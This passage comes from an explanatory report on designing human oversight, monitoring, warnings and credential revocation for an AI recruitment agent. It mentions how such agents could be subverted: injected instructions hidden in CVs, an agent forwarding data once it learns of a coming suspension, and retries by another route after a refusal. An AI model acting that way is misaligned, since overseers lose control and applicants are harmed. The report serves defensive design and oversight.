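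The draft also has a clause on "Overload and conflict". The kind of conflict is unclear from the heading, but it could be contradictory alerts or two overseers who disagree. As an example of overload, suppose the agent handles 100 applications a day, at about 20 actions each, and 70 of them end in a rejection. If a recruiter spends four minutes on each rejection, the reviews take 4 hours and 40 minutes. Spending four minutes on each of the 2,000 actions would take more than 133 hours, a full day's work for almost 17 people.

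### Sorting the agent's actions

Choosing which actions a person reviews starts with a list, which should cover what the agent does in other systems, the data that passes through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Nannini and colleagues consider compiling a complete list the provider's most basic compliance task. Building it from the agent's credentials is safer than building it from the product description, because credentials can permit actions nobody intends. For example, the recruitment agent's database key might allow it to delete an applicant's record. The employer should either remove that permission or add deletion to the list.

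The next step is to rate each action for severity, reversibility and reaction time. Severity is the worst effect the action could plausibly have on someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. It also depends on how many people are affected, so a scoring error that affects every applicant with a foreign degree is more severe than one that affects a single applicant. Reversibility depends on whether the employer can undo the harm to the person, which may be harder than restoring an old value in a database.

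The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Under this advice, lower-risk applications may progress faster. The statement gives policy advice about whole deployments, but the same reasoning applies to single actions.

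The employer can then assign each action to one of three levels. Amazon's cloud business proposes such a scheme in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. AWS recommends enforcing the levels at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't carry out an action before the check. (The page promotes Amazon's own products for this, but the idea doesn't depend on them.)

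If the "or" in the last category is read literally, a recruiter would have to review every acknowledgement e-mail, since nobody can unsend one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, raises the same difficulty by listing "sending communications", along with permanently deleting data and making payments, among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. But a fixed message that only confirms receipt of an application can hardly hurt anyone. It seems more sensible to let an action run without review if even its worst effect is minor, whether or not the employer can reverse it.

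More serious actions can run with notice if the employer can reverse them and a person has enough time to respond. Everything else waits for approval. For the recruitment agent, this gives the following starting point:

| Action | Severity | Can the employer reverse it? | Reaction time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a CV | Low, if the person applied | There is usually nothing to reverse | Very short | Runs freely |
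| Changing a ranking | High, if recruiters rely on it | Yes, until someone acts on it | Hours or days | Runs with notice |
| Booking an interview | Moderate | Mostly, with an apology | Until the candidate makes arrangements | Runs with notice |
| Sending a rejection | High | No | Seconds, unless the software holds it | Waits for approval |

The ranking is the hardest of these actions to schedule for review. An error in it does no harm while the recruiter can still correct it, so having the recruiter approve each change would waste time. But if the recruiter opens only the top five applications, the ranking is in effect the decision, as the score was in the SCHUFA case. The employer should add an approval point when the ranking becomes a shortlist, and show the recruiter some of the applicants who narrowly missed it.

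The AEPD also recommends human checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as an agent entering a database outside its scope of work. The recruitment agent can normally open files without review, but if it opened the file of someone who had never applied, the software should alert a person.

A recruiter who has to approve an agent's action also needs enough information to disagree with it. AWS wants each request to include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions. Before approving a rejection, the recruiter should also see the CV, because the agent's account of its reasoning may repeat the error that led to the low score. AWS suggests that software filter out clear policy violations first, so that people review the ambiguous cases.

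The last step is to compare the time approvals take with the time available for them. If the 70 rejections a day take 4 hours and 40 minutes to review and the recruiter has two hours, the employer needs a second recruiter or fewer automated rejections. Moving rejections down to "runs with notice" would remove the time shortage, but it would leave candidates without protection where they need it most.

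### The Spanish regulator's "rule of 2"

Rating actions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination of permissions. The AEPD's guidance, published in February 2026, includes a quick test for this, the "rule of 2". It began in 2021 as a security rule for software that runs in web browsers, and several organisations have since adapted it to AI agents. The rule concerns three properties:

- The agent processes information from sources that nobody controls, such as incoming e-mail.
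- It can reach sensitive information.
- It can take actions automatically.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers e-mail. It could have three properties: it reads messages that might contain an attack, it has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive data, and it can send replies or rewrite files by itself. An organisation may allow an agent to have two of these properties, but not all three.

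Each permitted pair of capabilities comes with a condition. An agent that handles uncontrolled information and can reach sensitive data may act only under human supervision. An agent that can reach sensitive data and act automatically may work only with information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee. An agent that handles uncontrolled information and acts automatically must not have access to sensitive or personal data.

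The recruitment agent has all three properties. Strangers write the CVs, the applicant database contains personal data, and the agent sends e-mails on its own. Without personal data it would have nothing to rank, and the employer can't vouch for what applicants send in, so the remaining option is human supervision of the agent's actions. The AEPD applies this condition to actions with an effect "inside or outside the organization", which would include changing a ranking and booking an interview. This wording doesn't make clear whether notifying the recruiter is enough supervision or whether each change needs approval. If each change needs approval, the table above is too lenient.

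The employer could also split the agent in two. One part would read and score CVs but have no credentials for e-mail or the calendar. The other would have no access to CVs and would send fixed messages to people on a list that a recruiter had approved. Hidden instructions in a CV might still distort a score, but they could not make the agent e-mail the applicant database to a stranger.

The AEPD calls the rule a cybersecurity-focused minimum and a good starting point for analysis. The rule does not address an agent that scores honest CVs unfairly. The guidance also concerns data protection law, so satisfying the rule would not show that an employer meets Article 14 of the AI Act.

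### When harmless steps add up

The employer can use the rule of 2 to check what an agent would be able to do before switching it on. A path-based policy checks what the agent has already done in its current task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines the path as the sequence of steps so far, and argues that many violations come from the sequence rather than any one step. For example, reading a database and sending an e-mail are both normal, but an agent that reads confidential records and then e-mails someone outside the company may be leaking data.

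The recruitment agent opens candidates' files and sends messages all day. Ordinary access control would let it open 30 files and then send an e-mail, because it has permission for both. A path-based policy could stop the e-mail because the agent had opened 30 files first.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines each policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity and registered details (A), its path so far (P), the action it proposes to take next (s), and a record shared across all the organisation's agents (Σ). The function returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

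One of the paper's policies requires approval before external actions. In slightly simplified notation:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = 1 if A is a high-risk agent, s is an external action, and P contains no human approval; otherwise π = 0.

If the recruitment agent proposes to send a rejection e-mail and nobody has approved anything in this task, the function returns 1 and the software stops the e-mail. Once the task includes a recruiter's approval, the function returns 0 and the e-mail can go out.

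The rule has a gap because any earlier approval in the same task satisfies it. A recruiter who approved an interview invitation in the morning could unknowingly have allowed the agent to send 50 rejections in the afternoon. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an organisation must decide what an approval permits in later steps. For rejections, each approval should cover one message to one candidate, with exactly the text the recruiter saw, and should expire once the agent has used it.

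When several policies apply to the same action, the paper calculates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them: v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, where each π is the probability that the action breaks one particular policy. The software then lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it, depending on v. During a pause, the software can ask a person for approval. A block ends the task and escalates the incident, passing it to a person under a set rule.

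The formula can produce odd results when there are many policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The paper acknowledges this problem and notes that current scores are closer to ratings of seriousness than to measured probabilities. It recommends first running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done. A yes-or-no rule, such as the one on approval, avoids much of this difficulty.

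*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and at least two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company behind its reference implementation. The case for looking at sequences of actions does not depend on that product. A more basic limitation is that the check works only if every action passes through it. An agent that can write and run its own code might reach the mail server by another route. The recruitment agent does not need to run code, so the software company can leave that ability out.

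### Letting other work continue

Approval would hold up a lot of work if the whole agent stopped each time it had to wait for a recruiter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which the software saves the path of a paused task and resumes from there after the decision. Developers choose how much other work can continue in the meantime. For the recruitment agent, the natural solution is to make each application a separate task, so that the agent can read and score candidate 312 while the rejection of candidate 311 waits.

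Some actions depend on the pending decision even though they belong to another task. A useful test is whether an action would still be right whatever the recruiter decides. Scoring candidate 312 against the job description passes, but telling the hiring manager that the shortlist is final fails because the recruiter may still add candidate 311.

If 70 rejections arrive evenly over eight hours and each waits two hours on average, about 17 are in the queue at any time. An application may change during the wait, for example if the candidate sends a missing certificate. The software should therefore check the application again just before sending the rejection, and return the case to the recruiter if anything has changed since the approval.

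AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. It recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a rejection e-mail, the safe default is not to send it. If the software sent it when the time ran out, the approval step would only delay it. But leaving it unsent keeps the recipient waiting for an answer, so a second reviewer is better when the first is ill or on holiday.

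The same fault can also affect separate tasks. Suppose the recruiter blocks three rejections in one morning because the agent misread the dates on scanned CVs. Every other candidate who sent a scan may also have a wrong score, including those whose rejections the recruiter has already approved. The software should then stop scoring scanned CVs and alert a person, but keep processing applications in other formats.

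## From first warning to the decision to revoke

No EU text requires a warning before an organisation revokes an AI agent's credentials. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can detect anomalies and stop a high-risk system in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend such a system if it has reason to think that using the system may present a risk. The Act does not regulate the steps between the first anomaly and the stop.

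Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the work it supported. In the guide's example of a smart insulin pump, medical and technical staff manage the alerts. The guide doesn't cover warnings before revocation.

EU law is more specific in finance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all of their unexecuted orders. A bank that blocks a payment card on suspicion of fraud must tell the customer beforehand where possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards. Neither rule covers a recruitment agent, so an employer must build its own procedure from Article 14's aims and published engineering practice. The five-state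 procedure below is one proposal, and its time limits are examples.

### Five states

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish four states of an agent's credential: registered, active, suspended and retired, with no state that gives partial access. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a more gradual series of sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban. Johnson simulated the wider protocol with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

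For the recruitment agent, the employer could use these five states:

| State | Trigger | Who is told | What the agent may do | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No open problem | Nobody, but the software keeps a log | Everything its permissions allow, with rejections waiting for approval | None | Does not apply |
| Warned | A reversible problem that nobody has explained | The recruiter on duty and a deputy | The same as before | 30 minutes | Restricted |
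| Restricted | An unanswered warning, or a sign of harm to candidates | Also the head of recruitment | Read, score and send acknowledgements | 2 hours | Suspended |
| Suspended | An unanswered restriction, signs of an attack, or a person pressing "stop" | Also IT security and the software company | Nothing | 5 working days | Revoked |
| Revoked | A stolen credential, or a decision that the agent should no longer have the access | Everyone above | Nothing that needs the old credential | None | Access stays closed |

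The restriction in the table suits a fault in scoring. If the agent were double-booking meeting rooms, the employer would cut off its access to the calendar instead and let the e-mails continue.

A suspension has to cover work already waiting. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make economic transactions, includes an emergency freeze that rejects all pending review requests, blocks every new action with an error message and stays in force after a restart. *AEGIS* (2026), a draft specification for managing agents' identities and access, instead requires each queued action to be checked again after a revocation. Cancelling the proposals in the rejection queue is safer than rechecking them, because a fault that led to the suspension may also have produced them, and a repaired agent can propose them again.

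Once a suspension has stopped an agent from acting, there is rarely a reason to rush the decision to revoke, which depends on whether the agent should have this access at all. The exception is a stolen credential, because a thief can keep using it from another computer while the agent is suspended.

Anyone on duty should be able to tighten the limits alone, up to a full suspension. Loosening them should take someone more senior. The head of recruitment could lift a restriction, but ending a suspension would also need the agreement of IT security, because a head of recruitment who is behind on filling vacancies has a motive to switch the agent back on early. The trading rules have a similar safeguard. Under a provision reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal database, both the trader in charge and a risk control function monitor the algorithm in real time. The risk function must not be subordinate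 to the trader and must be able to challenge them.

Revocation should normally take the same two people. For a stolen key, IT security should be able to act alone and explain afterwards.

### Why silence should tighten the limits

When a deadline passes without an answer, the software must either leave the agent's limits unchanged or tighten them. Every missed deadline in the table leads to tighter limits, because people often fail to act on warnings. *Want your cloud to be more secure?* (Urena, 2024) reports that project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google had tried to contact them. The figure comes from an early 2023 Google report and concerns cloud customers who received notices from an outside company, and some of those notices may never have reached the right person. A recruiter on duty should do better, but a procedure that depends on the recruiter's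 answer would fail on a day of back-to-back interviews.

Google has since changed its default. Liu and Martucci (2024) announced in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* that, from 16 June 2024, Google would automatically disable any key it found in a public code repository unless the customer had opted out. The opt-out setting, "WAIT_FOR_ABUSE", leaves an exposed key working, although Google may still disable the key if someone uses it in ways that harm Google's cloud. Owners get a notice in both cases.

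AWS attaches a quarantine policy to an exposed key before it contacts the customer. The policy blocks certain risky actions but leaves the key working. The current version, last edited in March 2026, aims to limit the damage from fraud without affecting the customer's existing resources. Both AWS and Google act without waiting for the owner to reply, but in the table's terms AWS's quarantine is a restriction, while Google's default is close to a suspension.

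The same choice arises when an agent is waiting for a single approval. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the safe default for an unanswered request is typically to block the operation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated agent stays suspended until the higher authority responds, so the escalation still needs a deadline.

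Tighter limits delay legitimate work. Liu and Martucci acknowledge that disabling keys automatically might disrupt customers' production work. If the recruitment agent spends two hours in the restricted state, about 17 rejections and seven or eight interview invitations go out late, and a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime. The employer can reduce these delays with a continuity plan of the kind AESIA recommends, in which recruiters send urgent invitations by hand.

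An attacker could also exploit the rule by submitting CVs designed to set off alerts until the software shuts the agent down. AEGIS treats the kill switch as a high-value target for this reason and lets only authorised people activate it. That protection doesn't help when a missed deadline tightens the limits without anyone's order, so it matters that the first two automatic steps, restriction and suspension, are reversible.

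The last automatic step, from suspension to revocation, is the most debatable. The employer could lose three working credentials because someone was away for a week. But if nobody has looked at a suspended agent for five working days, its keys are of little use to the employer and could still be useful to a thief. IT security can also issue new ones. Revocation should leave the logs untouched so that someone can still investigate.

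Silence should not trigger tighter restrictions on an agent that is dangerous to stop, such as one that balances an electricity grid. That agent would need a simpler control system as its safe fallback. Silence is a suitable trigger in recruitment, because a late e-mail is nearly always less harmful than an unfair rejection. The deadlines must also run whenever the agent does. If an agent works through the night but its 30-minute limit starts at nine in the morning, the limit is in effect many hours long.

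### What sets off a warning

Microsoft publishes the signs that its identity service, Entra, uses to flag agents as risky. The service learns an agent's normal activity and looks for departures from it, such as access to unfamiliar resources, a jump in sign-ins, or failed attempts to reach something the agent isn't authorised to use. Surapani and colleagues name leaked credentials, abnormal call patterns and detected injections (hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) as reasons for revocation. The recruitment agent also needs triggers for unfair outcomes, which security products are not designed to find.

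An agent's attempts to exceed its permissions are the easiest to detect, because the receiving system refuses the request. A single refusal may only mean that the model generated a wrong file name, but ten attempts to open the payroll folder warrant a suspension, even if they all fail.

Volume is unusual when it departs from the agent's own baseline of about four actions a minute. The cause could be an attack, a program stuck in a loop, or the closing date of a popular vacancy. The employer can avoid many false alarms by entering closing dates in advance.

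Changes in outcomes for a group of people take much longer to detect. Suppose a quarter of the 100 daily applicants have a career break on their CV, which is about three an hour, and the agent normally rejects 70% of all applicants. If it began to reject everyone with a career break, the first five rejections would be weak evidence of a change, because a run of that length happens by chance about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The chance falls below 5% only after nine such candidates, which takes nearly three hours. Comparing scores instead of decisions can reveal the change sooner, since a drop in score from 0.7 to 0.4 is informative even if the agent would have rejected the candidate anyway.

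Signs of a stolen credential include a request from an unknown network address, a key in a public code repository, and activity when the agent wasn't running. Entra also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account looks compromised. That matters for the recruitment agent because its e-mail and calendar tokens come from the head of recruitment. These signs should lead straight to suspension, and to revocation of the key if IT security confirms them.

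Complaints arrive late, but they can reveal faults that nobody predicted. For example, a rejected candidate may write that the agent ignored ten years of experience. Two similar complaints in a week should open a case even if every automatic measure looks normal.

Path-based policies can also set off a warning, and they should keep running after a person has approved an action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching an approval request through steps that each look innocent.

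How far an employer can rely on these triggers depends on their speed and on what kind of software does the rating. Microsoft's detections for agents are currently all offline, meaning they run after the event. They can support an investigation, but a 30-minute deadline needs faster signals. EU trading rules, by comparison, require an alert within five seconds of the event. For the rating, AWS advises against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because a hidden sentence in a CV could mislead both. It recommends fixed rules, with a language model's rating at most as an extra input that those rules re-check.

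Johnson suggests using the pattern of errors to tell a broken agent from a hostile one. Random errors would point to a malfunction, and the agent would be quarantined for a limited time without a penalty. Systematic bias would point to hostile intent. This distinction could mislead an employer, because a careless software update could also cause systematic bias, such as marking down everyone with a career break. The first response should depend on the harm the agent could do in the next hour, since establishing the cause of the errors often takes days.

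### Forty-two alerts a day

A detector that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 2 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful, and that the detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On an average day this gives:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9
- false alerts: 0.02 × 1,998 ≈ 40
- total: about 42, of which about 2 are real

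Only one alert in 22 is real. At six minutes per alert, checking them would take the recruiter 4 hours and 11 minutes a day. Reviewing 70 rejections would take another 4 hours and 40 minutes, bringing the total to more than an eight-hour day. The detector would also miss one harmful action every ten working days.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly changes the workload. If it caught 99% of harmful actions, there would still be about 42 alerts. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would cut the number to about 22.

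Applying the detector to fewer actions helps even more. With 100 applications a day, the agent writes 100 scores, proposes 70 rejections and sends 30 invitations. If both harmful actions are among these 200, the same detector produces about four false alerts and two real ones, so roughly one alert in three is real. Checking them all takes 35 minutes. The employer would still need to monitor the other 1,800 actions, but fixed rules, such as the alert on files of people who never applied, can do much of this monitoring.

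The employer could also tell the software to ignore patterns that have proved harmless. AWS discusses a similar shortcut for approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go through. It recommends that each permission be narrow, easy to audit and revocable, and advises against blanket permissions because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations. Under this approach, the employer could tell the software to ignore high e-mail volume on the closing date of vacancy 14, but not at all times.

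Most alerts should therefore not start a 30-minute clock. With 42 alerts in eight hours, one would arrive about every 11 minutes, so a recruiter in a long meeting would always come back to a restricted agent. The software should group alerts with the same likely cause into one case and issue a warning only when the case passes a threshold.

The number of alerts can itself be a signal. Forty false alerts a day is five an hour on average. If they are independent, twelve or more would occur in the same hour by chance only about once in 23 working days, so a cluster that large is a good reason for a warning. But false alerts are often not independent. A new CV template from a popular job site could set off twenty at once, and a person would need to recognise this.

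### When the agent may keep running

During the warning period, the employer accepts some risk of harm to avoid a needless stop. A short calculation can compare the two. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, C the harm a needless stop would cause, h the harm per minute if the problem is real, and T the length of the warning period in minutes.

If the employer stops the agent at once, it wastes C whenever the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it lets the agent run, the expected harm is p × h × T. The agent should therefore keep running only if

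(1 − p)C > phT.

Suppose the agent is making three times as many room bookings as usual. Earlier alerts of this kind pointed to a real problem 30% of the time, so p = 0.3. A needless stop would cost €400, because recruiters would do the agent's work by hand for half a day. The warning period is 30 minutes.

If these are the employer's own meeting rooms, each minute of wrong bookings might cost €5 in staff time to undo. The expected cost of stopping is 0.7 × €400 = €280, and the expected harm of continuing is 0.3 × €5 × 30 = €45, so the agent can keep running while someone checks.

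If the agent is instead booking rooms at a conference centre that charges for cancellations, and the harm is €60 a minute, the expected harm of continuing rises to 0.3 × €60 × 30 = €540. This is more than €280, so the employer should stop the agent first. It could also shorten the warning to 15 minutes, which would just pass the test because the expected harm reaches €280 at a little under 16 minutes.

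A restriction often has a lower expected cost than either alternative. If switching off only the calendar costs €50 when the alarm is false, the expected cost is 0.7 × €50 = €35. That is less than €45, so the employer should switch off the calendar even in the first case, where stopping the whole agent would have been wasteful.

The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that the harm grows at a steady rate, that somebody ends it when T runs out, and that stopping a faulty agent has no downside. If the software takes five minutes to carry out a stop, those minutes belong in T. The value of p should come from the employer's own record of past alerts. That record won't exist in the first weeks, so it makes sense to use a high value until it does.

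Irreversible harm and harm to people's rights should bypass this calculation. The employer pays C, but the candidate suffers h, the harm of unfair treatment. Because the employer would also estimate h, an employer in a hurry could justify almost anything by choosing a low figure. Article 14 does not mention weighing risks to people's rights against the cost of an idle agent. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, sends every irreversible action to a person, even if it appears to comply with all the rules. AESIA considers review after the fact a poor fit for high-risk uses, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

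A bypass should apply only to the affected action, which the software can hold while other work continues. Taken literally, it could stop the agent at every faint suspicion about a rejection. If the doubt concerns all rejections, the software holds all of them, which is the restricted state in the table.

### What a useful warning contains

A warning has to give someone who was thinking about something else enough information to make a good decision within minutes. When AWS detects an exposed key, it tells the customer which key it is, how it was exposed if known, when AWS detected the exposure, and what to do next. The escalation messages in *Think Before You Act* have three parts: the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning about whether the action was permissible.

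Neither list includes what happens if nobody answers, and a warning before revocation needs that above all. For the recruitment agent, a notice might read:

> The recruitment agent's average candidate score has fallen by 0.08 since 09:00, after last night's software update. The five lowest-scoring CVs are attached. The agent is still running, but it will lose permission to send rejections and invitations if nobody responds by 10:30. This alert also went to the deputy recruiter. You can choose "no problem found", "restrict now" or "stop the agent".

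The notice gives the measurement before any explanation and includes CVs that the recruiter can check. The case file can include the agent's account of its scores, but this should come after the evidence, because a fluent explanation might persuade readers before they have seen the evidence. AWS recommends storing the full context before sending the notification and letting the reviewer open it in the same secure interface where they decide. This also keeps applicants' personal data out of the message.

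An administrator reviewing a flagged agent in Microsoft's service can confirm that it is compromised, confirm that it is safe, dismiss the risk or disable the agent. "Confirm safe" is for false alarms, and choosing it instructs the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss" can mean that the alert was correct but the activity was harmless, and that the system should continue to flag it. A recruiter who chooses "Confirm safe" when they mean "Dismiss" could stop useful alerts without realising it.

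Warnings should go to named people. Liu and Martucci stress that customers must keep their security contacts up to date, and a notice sent to a recruiter who has left will reach nobody. The recruiter on duty and the deputy should get the warning at the same time, since waiting for the recruiter to miss it before alerting the deputy would use up part of the 30 minutes. A more senior manager should be told only if the case is escalated, because a manager who gets every warning will soon start ignoring them.

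AWS sends warnings about the same incident through a dashboard, an e-mail and a support case. For the recruitment agent, e-mail is the worst choice on its own, because the agent holds a token for the head of recruitment's account. If that token allows reading and deleting messages, the agent could delete the warning, and an attacker who controlled the agent could read it. A phone notification from a separate system avoids this problem. The notification is worth testing outside office hours, when a wrong number is most likely to go unnoticed.

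### Whether to tell the agent

There are also practical reasons to tell the agent. An agent given notice could finish the booking it has started, save its place and list what it leaves undone. If it isn't told why a request was refused, it may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try again, or look for another way to reach the same goal. Johnson wants agents and their operators to be able to look up an agent's sanctions and the rules that apply to it.

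Advance warning of a revocation gives a compromised agent time to act. AEGIS describes how an agent that is aware of a coming revocation might attempt high-impact actions before it takes effect. At four actions a minute, a 30-minute warning is enough for about 125 actions. Even an agent with no aim of its own might do this, since a sentence hidden in a CV could instruct it to forward the applicant database as soon as it receives a notice of suspension.

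AEGIS requires that a revoked credential stop working for every action not yet carried out, including those already waiting for approval, and that a kill switch take no more than 60 seconds. These measures protect the employer only after somebody has ordered the revocation. During the warning period before that, the agent may still use the credential as usual.

Cutting permissions first answers much of the objection. The software removes the agent's ability to send messages, export data and change bookings before telling it that these functions are unavailable and that it should save its work. A compromised agent can then do little with that information. It might still alter scores, but the employer can restore them from an earlier copy.

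Telling the agent also has limited benefit. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so a warning will not deter them from repeating a mistake later. This is why Johnson insists that the system enforce sanctions by technical means. Ordinary software can also do most of the tidying up, for example by listing every invitation without a matching calendar entry. The recruitment agent therefore needs no notice while it is in the warned state. Notice after the restriction is more useful when only the agent can describe its unfinished work, such as when it is halfway through reorganising a database.

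### A morning with a faulty update

In this invented incident, the software company installs an overnight update that changes how the agent reads employment dates, and the agent starts to treat months without a job as missing experience. It gives low scores to people who took time off for children, illness or study, and proposes to reject them. Because more women than men take career breaks to care for children, this could be indirect sex discrimination.

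| Time | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts work with the new version. Each score looks ordinary on its own. | Normal |
| 09:30 | The recruiter begins reviewing four proposed rejections, at four minutes each. | Normal |
| 09:46 | The recruiter has approved all four, including one for a woman with a two-year break, and leaves for an interview. | Normal |
| 10:00 | After 12 applications, the average score is 0.08 below last month's. This could be chance, and the employer can correct scores. The software warns the recruiter and the deputy by phone. | Warned |
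| 10:30 | Nobody has answered. The software blocks rejections, invitations and bookings, and notifies the head of recruitment. Eleven proposed rejections are waiting, four of them for people with career breaks. | Restricted |
| 10:34 | The deputy opens the warning and starts reading the lowest-scoring CVs. | Restricted |
| 10:46 | The deputy has read three CVs. All three candidates are qualified, and all three have a gap. | Restricted |
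| 10:48 | The deputy closes the gap in a test copy of one CV. Its score rises from 0.41 to 0.72. | Restricted |
| 10:50 | The deputy stops the agent. The software cancels the eleven proposals and informs IT security and the software company. | Suspended |
| 11:15 | IT security finds no unknown addresses and no unusual downloads in the logs. The update is the only change. | Suspended |
| 11:40 | The head of recruitment and IT security decide what to do with each credential. | Suspended; e-mail token revoked |

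At 11:40 the two managers revoke the e-mail token, because it lets the agent send any message in the head of recruitment's name. From now on they want the agent only to draft rejections, which requires a new token with fewer permissions. They have no reason to revoke the database key or the calendar token, since nobody has stolen them and the fault is in the scoring, so they keep both suspended until the software company has repaired the agent.

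The agent performed about 460 actions between 09:00 and the stop. The first restriction came half an hour after the warning. A ten-minute limit would have restricted the agent at 10:10, but also on many mornings when a small drop in scores was due to chance. In this case the delay did no harm, because no rejection could go out without an approval and the recruiter was in an interview.

The trigger for unequal outcomes would not have helped in time, because by 10:50 the agent had scored only about six people with career breaks. At the usual rejection rate, six rejections in a row happen by chance 12% of the time. The first sign came from a cruder measure, the average score of all candidates, and the deputy found the cause by reading CVs.

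If the agent had carried on as before when the recruiter didn't reply, the recruiter would have come back from the interview to a growing queue of rejections and an old message about average scores. Some of the four waiting candidates with career breaks might then have received a rejection. Before the woman's rejection went out at 09:46, the recruiter had spent four minutes on her case, with her CV on the screen, and had agreed with the agent.

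## Revoking credentials and stopping the agent safely

At 11:40 in the invented incident, two managers decided to revoke the recruitment agent's e-mail token. Their decision has no effect until the mail server starts refusing the token. An administrator first has to send the order to the server that issued the token, and the order then has to reach every system that accepts it. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a stop that ends in a safe state, but internet standards define how credentials are revoked. The stop must be enforced outside the model because the model can fail to follow an instruction to stop.

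### From the order to the refusal

The agent's e-mail and calendar tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access. For each service, the agent's software usually holds an access token, which it sends with every request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token from the authorisation server when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for revoking a token. The software that holds the token sends it to the authorisation server's revocation address and proves its identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that software, then invalidates it.

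This procedure suits an app whose user has just logged out. It is a poor emergency stop because the software that runs the agent sends the request, and that software may have failed. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recognise two other routes. The user who delegated the access can withdraw it, and the authorisation server can invalidate tokens on its own to counter a threat. The employer should rely on these routes so that the head of recruitment or an IT administrator can cut off the agent's access without depending on the agent.

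Revoking only the access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software can then fetch a new access token within seconds. When the refresh token is revoked, the standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the server also cancel the access tokens that belong to the same approval. Some servers can't revoke access tokens at all. If the server doesn't cancel the current access token, it works until it expires.

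The server also returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one it doesn't recognise, because an invalid token is useless anyway. A script can therefore submit the wrong string and still get a success code. A better test is to send the mail server a harmless request with the old token and see whether it refuses.

In a simple set-up, the database checks the agent's key against its own list, so deleting the key from that list takes effect at the next request.

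### How many actions get through

Access tokens come in two main designs. One is a random string that means nothing by itself, so the mail server has to ask the authorisation server what it permits. The other is self-contained and carries the permissions, the expiry time and a digital signature. The mail server can check this signature quickly by itself, but the signature stays valid after someone revokes the token. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that revoking self-contained tokens immediately required extra communication between the two servers, for which no standard existed.

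The number of actions an agent can still perform is its rate multiplied by the time the token keeps working. For the recruitment agent, at four actions a minute:

| How the receiving system checks the token | Longest time it still works | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token with 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | About 240 |
| Self-contained token with 5 minutes left | 5 minutes | About 20 |
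| Question to the issuer, with the answer reused for 1 minute | 1 minute | About 4 |
| Question to the issuer on every call | The time one call takes | Almost none |

These are upper limits. If the order comes at a random moment in a 60-minute token's life, the token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for about 120 actions.

The figure of 240 also holds only if every action needs the revoked token. With 100 applications a day, the agent sends about 200 e-mails (100 acknowledgements, 70 rejections and 30 invitations), or 25 an hour. A faulty agent working at its usual pace could send about 25 more e-mails if its token had an hour left before expiring.

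A thief has no reason to keep to that pace. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, puts the speed of AI agents at 5,000 operations a minute, or 300,000 an hour. The figure comes from Okta, which sells identity software and employs Kolhe, and most mail servers would block a sender long before it reached that volume. But the figure shows why a token's remaining life matters much more after a theft than after a scoring error.

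Tokens commonly last an hour. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a July draft (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), defines a short-lived token as one that lasts no more than 60 minutes. That definition covers tokens for systems that receive security notices, and an hour would be a long time for an agent that writes to job applicants.

Five-minute tokens would cut the gap to 20 actions without any change to the mail server. The agent's software would have to renew each token 12 times an hour, and the authorisation server could refuse any renewal. But an outage of more than five minutes at the authorisation server would stop the agent without anyone ordering it.

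### What it costs to check every call

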